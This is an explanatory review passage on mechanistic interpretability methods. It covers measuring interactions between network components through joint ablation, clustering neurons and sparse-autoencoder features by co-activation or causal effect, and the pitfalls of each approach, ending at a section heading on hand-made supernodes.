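# Clustering neural-network components from data before measuring how they interact

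## Why group a network's components before measuring how they interact?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network turn inputs into outputs. Much of the work involves switching parts off and seeing what changes. But parts seldom act alone, so researchers also want to know which ones depend on each other and which can substitute for each other. A large network has far too many parts to test every combination, so one option is to group the parts and test the groups instead. Some researchers base the groups on the network's design, while others compute them from data by clustering parts that behave similarly across many inputs.

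### Components, and ways to remove them

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. A typical layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has thousands of neurons that each compute one number, called an activation. Heads and neurons add their outputs to a running total that later layers take as input. A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher can switch off or replace separately: a neuron, a head, a piece of a weight matrix, or a feature that a second network has learned from the activations.

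*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to a reference value such as its average, and rerunning the network. *Patching*, which is more targeted, replaces the component's activation with one saved from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing a component could damage anything it does, including its handling of English grammar. If the researcher instead patches in the activation from "The Louvre is in", only the landmark has changed, so any shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" points to components that deal with landmarks.

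Both methods need a separate run for every component. *Attribution* estimates how much a component contributed to an output with less computation. A common version multiplies the component's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the activation changed slightly. This scores every neuron with one forward and one backward pass, but it approximates the network as linear around its current state.

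Neurons are awkward units to study because one neuron does not always correspond to one intelligible computation. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies by token, and it contributes the product of the two to the reconstruction. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) ablates a feature by subtracting that product from the activation and leaving the rest unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because features can be ablated this way, they are components in the same sense as neurons and heads.

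### Two switches

Let *v* be any number that measures how well the network does something, such as the probability it gives to the right answer. The interaction between components *i* and *j* is

interaction(*i*, *j*) = *v*(all) − *v*(without *i*) − *v*(without *j*) + *v*(without both).

The same quantity is the loss from removing *i*, plus the loss from removing *j*, minus the loss from removing them together. If losses simply add up, it is zero. Three toy circuits with two switches, both on to begin with, give the three basic cases:

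| Output | *v*(all) | without *i* | without *j* | without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *i* AND *j* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| *i* OR *j* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *i* plus *j* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The value is positive when the two components together produce an effect that neither produces alone (*synergy*), and negative when either one is enough, so that removing only one changes little (*redundancy*).

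Testing one switch at a time is misleading in the OR row. Removing either *i* or *j* alone leaves the output at 1, so both switches look as if they do nothing. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) illustrates it with two people who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that cancels one throw at a time finds no cause.

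Networks can build an OR gate out of ordinary arithmetic. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), which is an OR gate when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. None of the three automatic search methods in that paper found both inputs of such a gate in a toy transformer. Attribution also misses both inputs when *x* and *y* are 1. The quantity inside the ReLU is then −1, so a small change to either input doesn't affect the output, and the gradient and both attribution scores are zero.

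Heimersheim and Nanda point out that OR gates can be found by working in the opposite direction, starting from a run on a corrupted prompt and restoring components one at a time, because each input to an OR gate brings the behaviour back by itself. But this test misses AND gates, since restoring only one of their inputs has no effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore run both kinds of test and compare the results to sort connections into AND, OR and "adder" gates. This saves work, but it only identifies the type of each connection. Measuring how strongly a pair interacts still requires removing both components at once.

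### Redundancy in real models

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary", and much of the signal for that name comes from three "name mover" heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduces the margin between the right name and the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest, which is a strongly negative interaction.

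However, heads labeled "backup" are not always redundant with the name movers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how each backup head's effect changes when the name movers are removed. One head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, an interaction of −0.26 by the formula above. (The paper subtracts in the other order, as Gong and colleagues do, so redundancy is positive in its tables.) Three other heads on the standard list barely interacted with the name movers. The paper also found the AND pattern between heads that track the repeated name and the later heads to which they pass its position. All 36 pairs of an earlier and a later head had positive interactions, up to about 0.5.

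Neurons can also be redundant. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers and tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts. For each subset, they measured the divergence of the predicted probabilities from the intact model's, where zero means no change. With all six neurons on, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. Removing just the neurons in layers 5 and 14 gave 0.65, an interaction of about −0.6 if *v* is minus the divergence. In other groups, removing one neuron can have a much larger effect. In a group that copies text from earlier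 in the prompt, it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

A negative interaction can come from a component that was already active, rather than from a backup that switches on after ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened a key signal in four language models and tracked 81 components downstream of it. The contributions of 68 components changed in proportion to the amount of signal removed. Of those 68, 52 oppose the signal even in the intact model, and their opposition weakens as the signal is removed. The size of a measured interaction also depends partly on the ablation method, because setting an activation to zero removes a different amount of signal than setting it to its average, and these amounts vary from prompt to prompt.

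### The cost of testing everything

The obvious remedy for missed redundancy is to ablate every pair, and perhaps every triple. The number of combinations grows quickly:

| Units | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 groups | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| 144 heads (GPT-2 small) | 10,296 | 487,344 | about 10⁴³ |
| 1,000 components | 499,500 | about 166 million | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 458,752 MLP neurons (Llama-3.1-8B) | about 105 billion | about 16 quadrillion | beyond listing |

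Measuring how two components interact takes at least one run of the network, which a researcher has to repeat over hundreds of prompts to get a stable average. A researcher can measure all pairs of attention heads in a small model this way, but measuring all pairs of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on just one prompt would take more than three years at a thousand runs per second.

Grouping reduces the number of runs needed. For example, 1,000 components can form 20 groups of 50, with all 50 members of a group switched off together. The same formula then applies with groups in place of *i* and *j*, and measuring all 190 pairs takes 211 runs per prompt, including the intact network and the single-group ablations. It is even possible to list all 1,048,576 subsets of the groups and, for a small enough model, run them. Running them all would also give the interactions among three or more groups and each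 group's average credit (its Shapley value).

Sampling combinations of components is the main alternative. Ma and colleagues took the 16 strongest SAE features on each prompt, which have 65,536 subsets, tested 384 of those subsets and fitted a model to the results. This method still requires choosing the 16 features first. The features' combined effect was often nearly the sum of their separate effects. For subject–verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, an additive fit left about 2% of the variation unexplained in the median case. Even so, adding terms for pairs of features improved the ranking of unseen feature combinations in all 18 pairings of model and behaviour. When they steered a model with combined features on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.59 to 0.78.

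### Ready-made groups and computed groups

A network's architecture already groups its components. Each neuron belongs to a layer and each slice of an attention matrix to a head, regardless of the prompts. The objection to using these groups is that nothing in training confines a function to one head or layer.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that functions spread across attention heads. It split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces, trained so that as few as possible matter on any one input. In the attention layer it examined most closely, every piece that determines where heads attend spanned more than one head. One pair of pieces produced attention to the most recent tokens across several heads, and ablating one of the pair sharply reduced that attention in every head that had shown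 it strongly. Ablating heads one by one would have divided this function and mixed each part with whatever else the head does.

Grouping by layer has the same problem. It puts the six "an" neurons of Shilov and colleagues into six different groups, each with 14,335 other neurons. Yet keeping only those six, plus four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removing the other 86,006 MLP neurons in the six layers preserved most predictions after "an". Measuring the interaction between two whole layers would be unlikely to isolate the rule behind those predictions.

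Hand-made groups have worked in at least one case. Vaidvanathan and colleagues credit much of the clarity of the GPT-2 name circuit to the original researchers' sorting of heads by functional role, and they ask whether anyone can automate the sorting. Attempts to do so rely on three kinds of signal. Clustering by activation puts components together when they are active on the same inputs. Clustering by causal effect puts them together when the same inputs drive them and they push the same outputs, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *ADAG*, a system that compares features by their attribution scores. Clustering by measured interaction puts them together when removing both has an effect that the separate removals do not predict; Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, group neurons this way. (They call positive values synergy, although their formula as printed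 gives an AND pair −1.)

Grouping components by measured interaction requires a value for every pair, and the reason for grouping was to avoid those measurements. Chowdhury and colleagues use a gradient estimate instead of joint ablations and still list the quadratic growth in computation as a limitation. Researchers therefore usually group components by activation or causal effect, before they know the interactions.

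The order matters because the choice of groups determines which interactions can appear. Suppose the output is *A* OR *B*, and a third component *C* does nothing. With the groups {*A*, *B*} and {*C*}, removing the first group loses everything, removing the second loses nothing, and the interaction between them is zero. If the same network is grouped as {*A*, *C*} and {*B*}, removing either group alone does no harm but removing both loses everything, so the interaction is −1. Gong and colleagues found a version of this problem in GPT-2. Their method looks for heads whose importance grows after a chosen group is removed. With the three name movers as that group, it ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time. From 5,000 random trios of heads, they then chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. With those trios as the chosen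 group, the figure averaged 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

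## How are neurons and learned features grouped by when they are active?

To group components by activity, a researcher runs the network over a large body of text, records each component's activation at every token, and computes the similarity of each pair of records. A clustering algorithm then merges the most similar components first and continues until all are in one group. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the groups. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, but comparing two stored records takes much less compute than rerunning the network with two components removed.

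The researcher has to choose a similarity measure, a merging rule and a height for the cut, and each choice can change which components end up in the same cluster.

### Measuring similarity

Researchers usually measure how similarly two neurons activate with the Pearson correlation, *r*. It is 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so researchers often record only whether each feature is active and count the tokens on which both are active.

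Raw counts of how often two components are active together favour components that are active very often. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in Llama-3.1-8B, although they counted attributions rather than activations. For each of ten million prompts, they listed the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores, then counted how often two neurons were listed together. Two unrelated neurons would be expected to share about 100,000 prompts by chance if each was listed for 10% of prompts, but only 0.1 if each was listed for 1,000 prompts. Five shared prompts are therefore no evidence that the common pair is related, but they are about 15 standard deviations above chance for the rare pair. Shilov and colleagues replaced each count with a z-score, the number of standard deviations from chance, and kept only pairs with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five shared prompts.

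Other measures correct for frequency in different ways. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tried five of them on SAE features from the language model Gemma 2 2B. This table applies four of the five, plus pointwise mutual information (PMI), to invented pairs of features on 10,000 tokens:

| Pair | Tokens each is active on | Tokens shared | Jaccard | Overlap | Simple matching | Phi | PMI |
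|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 100 and 100 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| General and specific | 1,000 and 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Unrelated | 100 and 100 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutually exclusive | 500 and 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −∞ |

Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is active. The Dice score always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared active tokens by the smaller of the two features' active-token counts. Simple matching is the share of tokens on which the features agree, including those on which both are inactive. Phi is the Pearson correlation between the two features' yes-or-no records of activity. PMI is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of how often the features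 are active together to how often they would be if they were independent.

The general-and-specific pair could be a feature for countries and a feature for Peru. Overlap scores the two as a perfect match, while Jaccard scores them as nearly unrelated. Simple matching suits sparse features poorly because it scores two unrelated rare features above this pair just for being inactive at the same time. PMI gives too much weight to chance matches between rare features. Two features that are each active on a single token, and happen to share it, score 13.3, far more than the near-duplicates. Comparing the scores with those from shuffled data helps guard against this. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which groups SAE features from two models of gene activity, links two features only if their PMI exceeds a level that shuffling reaches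 less than once in a thousand times.

The groups also depend on how close together two activations must be to count as simultaneous. Li and colleagues counted two features as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. That is long enough for the groups to reflect the topic or genre of a passage rather than particular words. When they asked for two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose features split into a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for scientific papers. The code-and-mathematics group appeared with all five measures, but the other boundaries depended on the measure used.

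Some researchers compare the directions along which features write their outputs, which requires only the SAE's weights and no activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Li and colleagues found that features in the same activity group tend to point in similar directions, far more than would be expected by chance. But a test on 16,000 features can detect even a loose correspondence, and their groups were very broad.

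For narrower groups, direction seems to be a bad guide. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used nine features in Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colours, days of the week and temperature, to test which of five measures scored features of the same concept as similar. Cosine similarity and the Pearson correlation of activation strengths both failed. Conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is, was one of the two measures that worked best. The test was small, but there is good reason to expect cosine similarity to fail, because the features that jointly describe a concept may need to point in nearly perpendicular directions to cover it.

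*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compares features by which words occur together near their strongest activations. In GPT-2 small, this method found families of features for punctuation, writing systems and code templates that clustering by direction had missed. The test text was synthetic, and the paper presents the method as a complement to simpler methods.

### Merging and cutting

Suppose four components have these correlations: *ab* 0.8, *cd* 0.8, *bc* 0.6, *ac* 0.3, *bd* 0.3 and *ad* 0.1. Clustering works with distances, and a common choice is 1 − *r*, which gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The algorithm starts by merging *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, both at a height of 0.2. It then needs a distance between two groups rather than two components, and the rule that supplies it is called the *linkage*:

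| Linkage | Distance between {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} | Result of cutting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single: the closest pair | 0.4 (*bc*) | {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} |
| Average: the mean of all four pairs | 0.675 | {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} |
| Complete: the furthest pair | 0.9 (*ad*) | {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} |

A cut at 0.5 keeps every merge below that height and discards the rest. Single linkage puts all four components in one group because *a* resembles *b*, *b* resembles *c* and *c* resembles *d*, even though *a* and *d* are almost uncorrelated. This effect, called chaining, can produce groups in a large network whose members have little in common. Average and complete linkage produce two groups at the same cut.

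The choice of linkage therefore affects which interactions a researcher can measure later. Here, single linkage puts *b* and *c* in one group, which hides any interaction between them.

The height of the cut matters as much. At 0.7, average linkage also merges everything, while complete linkage still gives two groups. The silhouette score is one way to choose the height. For each component, it is the mean distance to the nearest other group minus the mean distance to the rest of the component's own group, divided by the larger of the two. In the example, the average score is 0.69 for {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, but 0.30 if *c* and *d* are left as separate groups, so two groups are better by this measure. The score is undefined for a single group, so it can't show whether the components should be divided at all.

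Many studies of neural networks build a graph instead of a tree, linking every pair of components whose similarity exceeds a threshold and taking each connected piece as a group. This gives the same groups as single linkage cut at that threshold, so it is just as prone to chaining.

Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm, which resists chaining. In the version they chose, a group's score rises with the links inside it and falls by a fixed amount for every pair of members, so a long chain with few links scores poorly. Raising that amount, called the resolution, gives smaller groups. No single resolution suited every behaviour. The groups from any one resolution could account for at least one layer's contribution on no more than 5.7% of new prompts, while pooling the groups from six resolutions raised this to 10.3%. Shuffled groups reached 3%.

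Another limitation of trees and Leiden is that they put each component in exactly one group at any one cut or resolution. Shilov and colleagues note that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms, and the algorithm then has to separate it from some of its partners. Pooling groups from several resolutions only partly solves this.

### What the sign of a correlation changes

With the distance 1 − *r*, two components with a correlation *r* of −0.8 are 1.8 apart, further than two uncorrelated components. Some researchers use 1 − |*r*| instead, which puts the same two components 0.2 apart.

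In the four-component example, suppose we flip the signs of both *c* and *d* on every input. Their correlation with each other is still 0.8, but the four correlations between {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} become negative. With 1 − *r* as the distance, the closest pair across the two groups is now 1.1 apart, and even single linkage gives two groups at a cut of 0.5. With 1 − |*r*|, the distances don't change, and single linkage still gives one group.

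The choice between signed correlation and its absolute value depends on whether activations can be negative. Some neurons have activations of either sign, and if one neuron's activation is always minus another's, the two carry the same information. Taking the absolute value groups them together, which is usually what a researcher wants. But SAE features never have negative activations, so a negative correlation means that one tends to be inactive when the other is active, as with features for Monday and Tuesday. Taking the absolute value then mixes these alternatives with features that are active together.

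Taking the absolute value of the correlation often makes little practical difference for sparse features, because two features that are each inactive 95% of the time can't be strongly anti-correlated. The mutually exclusive features in the earlier table are never active on the same token, although chance alone would predict 25 shared tokens, but their phi is only −0.05. Its absolute value is still close to zero, so detecting mutually exclusive features requires a different measure.

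### Why features split as dictionaries grow

An SAE's features form its *dictionary*, and the researcher chooses how many there are. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that a single feature in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, a pattern called *feature splitting*. This is one reason to group features into families, since ablating one narrow feature may remove only a small part of a concept.

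Splitting follows partly from how SAEs learn. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. If tokens vary in language and part of speech, with ten options for each, twenty general features can describe every token, two at a time. A dictionary with room for 100 features can have one for every combination, such as "French noun", and reconstruct each token just as well with one active feature instead of two. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives a more extreme case in which, for one distribution of data, a random dictionary of 1,000 features scores better on the training objective than the best possible dictionary of two.

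This raises the question of whether the narrow features are real. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that they are, and that small dictionaries merge them because they have too few features to represent each one separately. Others have argued that the narrow features are composites, which the SAE learns only because they reduce the number of active features. The answer may vary from case to case, but some narrow features are hard to see as real concepts. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that simple yes-or-no features in GPT-2 small split into many smaller ones with no clear meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one such property, a position in the sentence, that is spread over at least ten features, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts.

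Bhalla and colleagues add a third possibility, for concepts that vary continuously. They found that SAE features divide up the representation of calendar years, with some active for a particular decade and others for a particular final digit. If a concept is a curve rather than a list of items, it has no correct number of features, and a larger dictionary can cut the curve into shorter pieces.

A related problem, *absorption*, is worse for grouping by activity. Suppose one feature represents countries and another represents Peru. The SAE can use one fewer active feature by adding the "country" direction to the Peru feature and leaving the country feature inactive whenever Peru comes up. The two features are then never active together, so no measure based on co-activation will show that they are related. Comparing their directions still would, even though direction did badly in the test by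 Bhalla and colleagues. If the original directions were perpendicular and equally strong, the cosine similarity between the country feature and the new Peru feature would be about 0.71.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that splitting and absorption need not persist as dictionaries grow. In its model, each family has one parent feature and two children, and the parent is active whenever either child is. The paper shows that a large enough SAE recovers all three. It acknowledges that this seems to conflict with the splitting and absorption found in experiments, and treats splitting as occurring at intermediate sizes. If that is right, families should become easier to find by co-activation in very large dictionaries, but researchers using today's SAEs still have to deal with missing parents.

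### Building families from co-occurrence

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential early method in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on embeddings (numerical summaries) of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. They distinguished splitting, which appears when comparing dictionaries of different sizes, from feature families, which exist within one dictionary. They define a family as one common, general feature (the parent) and several rarer, more specific ones (the children).

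The method first counts the abstracts on which each pair of features is active together. It then divides each count by how often one of the two features is active and discards values below 0.1. The result depends on which feature's frequency is used. If a parent feature is active on 1,000 abstracts and a child feature is active on only 100 of those, dividing by the child's frequency gives 1, while dividing by the parent's gives 0.1, which is right at the threshold.

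The researchers then kept only the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop, a structure called a maximum spanning tree. They pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one and defined a family as everything reachable from a feature that has no links pointing to it. Because each feature has only one place in a tree, they removed the parent features and rebuilt the tree, for three rounds in all. This revealed smaller families, including some that overlap, and the researchers discarded near-copies. A typical family had five to seven features.

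To check the result, they sorted the co-occurrence matrix so that each family formed a block along the diagonal, then calculated the ratio of the average value inside the blocks to the average outside. They did the same for a second matrix, which weights each co-occurrence by how strongly the two features are active. A ratio of 1 would mean that features are no more similar within families than between them.

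| Features in dictionary | Astrophysics: co-occurrence | Astrophysics: weighted by strength | Machine learning: co-occurrence | Machine learning: weighted by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 8.35 | 0.89 |
| 6,144 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 7.33 | 1.07 |
| 9,216 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.57 |

The co-occurrence ratios are weak evidence because the families were selected for high co-occurrence. The weighted ratios are a somewhat more independent check. They support the astrophysics families, but are about 1 for the two smaller machine-learning dictionaries. Depending on the dictionary, 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family that a language model could describe and recognise reliably.

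O'Neill and colleagues also tested the families in a search engine for papers, by strengthening or weakening all of a family's features in a query. A language model then guessed from the search results which topic had changed, and did about as well for whole families as for single features. Weakening a family worked better than rewriting the query in words, but strengthening one did not. The researchers suggest that removing a concept requires removing all its variants, whereas adding a general concept doesn't require adding every specific child concept. That fits with ablating a family as one unit, though search embeddings differ greatly from the inner layers of a language model.

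### Relatives that are never active together

Children of the same parent may look almost unrelated by the measures above, with only the shared parent connecting them. O'Neill and colleagues found that in the astrophysics dictionaries, parents were active with their children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children were with one another. *Tree SAE* (2026) makes low co-activation between siblings a goal. It learns parent and child features during training instead of clustering them afterwards, and reports that children of the same parent are active together less than 3% of the time. In one example, a general feature divides into separate features for company names and other cases.

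A shared parent can also be misleading, because a feature that is active on nearly every token will be active whenever any other feature is, and so will look like every other feature's parent. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes a recent proposal to require that the parent also help reconstruct the activation.

Image models can have related features that are rarely active at the same spot, such as one for curves that open upwards and another for curves that open to the left. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, found families of such features by building rotation and reflection symmetry into the dictionary. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations at once. Gorton's version took the activations of the image model InceptionV1 for an ordinary picture as input and learned to predict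 the activations for 32 versions of that picture (16 rotations, each with and without a reflection).

Each feature therefore had a direction made of 32 blocks, one for each version. Rotating a feature is equivalent to rearranging its blocks, so Gorton compared two features by trying all 32 rearrangements and keeping the highest cosine similarity. By this measure, two curve features that differ only in orientation are nearly identical. On a two-dimensional map, the features formed distinct clusters that largely matched families earlier researchers had identified by hand, while the features of an ordinary SAE formed less distinct clusters. Gorton compared the clusters by eye and did not score how well they separated. The method also requires knowing the relevant symmetry in advance, which is easy for rotated pictures but much harder for text.

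Bhalla and colleagues have a more general approach that works on text. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature is in one of two states, active (+1) or inactive (−1), and the model assigns each combination of states *s* a probability proportional to

exp( Σ *J*<sub>ij</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>j</sub> + Σ *h*<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub> ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The *h* values account for how often each feature is active. Each coupling *J* then measures how much two features depend on each other once the model has accounted for all the others. This solves two problems with raw counts: a feature that is active everywhere gets a large *h* instead of strong links to everything, and two features that coincide only because of a third need not have a strong link between them.

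The sign of a coupling shows how features share a concept. Features that jointly describe every instance of the concept have positive couplings, while features that each cover a separate part of it have strongly negative ones. The method groups features with strong couplings of either sign, so it can find both kinds of family. Coupling was the other measure that worked best in the nine-feature test. On a whole dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered families for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Still, Bhalla and colleagues call recovering families after training unreliable, because many features respond to a mixture of things, which makes the statistics less clear. They describe it as a workaround until there are SAEs that learn such families directly.

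### Groups that run through the layers

Each of these families lies within one layer, but a concept usually passes through many layers. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, using a handful of prompts. A typical prompt gives the capitals of three countries and then reads "The capital city of China is".

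One method takes the five most active SAE features in every layer at each token. It links two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9. It then drops every feature that is active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, and treats each connected set of remaining features as a group. This is single-linkage clustering with a very strict cutoff, limited to pairs in adjacent layers.

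A correlation above 0.9 means less when it is measured over a prompt of only a few dozen tokens. If two features are each active only on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they represent. The links may therefore show little more than that two features peak on the same word. This could explain why some groups for the word "beautiful" included features that automatic labels connect with Scotland, though Deng and colleagues suspect that the features have several meanings.

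The researchers tested whether the groups control the model's output. For a question about China's capital, they set the China group to zero, amplified the Nigeria group, and counted a success if the model answered "Abuja". They did the same with groups for relations, such as "capital" and "language", and with country and relation groups together. The test questions were worded differently from the prompts they had used to find the groups.

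| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The verb task asks for a verb's synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter. Steering towards the first three relations never worked, while steering towards "first letter" worked 81% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model may handle synonyms and antonyms differently because the right answer depends so much on context. They also suggest that other mechanisms, such as attention heads, may carry these relations.

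For country facts, the whole groups did better than the single most influential feature, which achieved 83%, 83% and 75%. The researchers conclude that many features together represent a concept. That seems likely, but a group has more features to begin with, so comparing it with other sets of the same size would be a fairer test of the grouping. Removing the country groups left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and 93% on translation. The verb groups were less specific, since removing them reduced accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

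These figures also depend on human choices. The algorithm produced several groups for each prompt, and the researchers picked which to use. For country facts, they chose by removing each group and looking at how the model's answers changed. For translation and verbs, no single group was good enough, so they combined several. For country facts and translation, they then kept only the features that recurred across prompts with the same concept or relation. Deng and colleagues believe a simple algorithm could replace this manual selection.

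Dropping common features makes the groups easier to interpret, but it leaves out components the model relies on heavily. When the researchers ablated those features in preliminary experiments, the model's output became incoherent.

### Measuring links between neuron groups

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, and also measured how groups in neighbouring layers affect each other. Their method starts from the output for one class, such as "bee", and finds the neurons in the layer below that influence it most, then the neurons that most influence those, and so on down the network. By default it keeps 16 neurons for each target. It scores influence by integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value.

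One method groups neurons using image patches rather than correlations. For each neuron, it collects the 50 patches that activate the neuron most and clusters them by the average activations they produce across the layer, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. A neuron might have one cluster of petal patches and another of insect patches. The method then clusters these patch clusters across all the selected neurons and groups neurons that share a kind of patch. A neuron that responds to both petals and insects can therefore belong to two groups, which an ordinary clustering tree does not allow.

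In ResNet50, one group of neurons for pink petals and another for green backgrounds were strongly active on many images that the model wrongly labelled "bee". Masking either group changed the model's prediction, while masking random neurons had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the groups influence the output and that the model relies partly on a bee's usual surroundings.

The strength of the link between two groups is the sum of the influence scores between their neurons. To check these scores, Cao and colleagues removed random sets of neurons and measured how much this changed the set of patches that most activated a target neuron. For single neurons, the correlation between this change and the score was above 0.6 in every layer and nearly perfect in some. The correlation declined for larger sets, up to 50 neurons. Some decline is expected, because adding up separate scores ignores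 the neurons' joint effects. A link measures how much one group contributes to another. The paper calls these links "functional interactions", but they are not interactions in the sense of the two-switch formula, which requires removing both groups together.

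## How are components grouped by their causal effect?

Two components can be active on the same tokens while one raises the probability of the right answer and the other lowers it. A correlation between their activations would not reveal this difference, but clustering by causal effect can separate them. Most work of this kind starts from an attribution graph.

### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows which components led from one prompt to one output, and how much each contributed to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from the features of a *transcoder*. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input rather than to reconstruct activations. Its features can therefore replace the MLP's neurons. When the researchers replaced the neurons throughout an 18-layer model,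 the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts.

To study a single prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, as fixed error terms. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. One feature's direct effect on a later one is then linear:

link(*s* → *t*) = *a*<sub>s</sub> × *w*<sub>st</sub>

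Here *a*<sub>s</sub> is the activation of the earlier feature, and *w*<sub>st</sub> is the total weight of the direct paths from that feature to the later one. The links into a feature add up to its total input. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They typically remove about 90% of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the influence on the output. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

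The graphs have two gaps that matter when looking for redundancy. They include only active features, so a backup that becomes active only after an ablation doesn't appear. They also hold attention fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as the right year.

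### Supernodes made by hand

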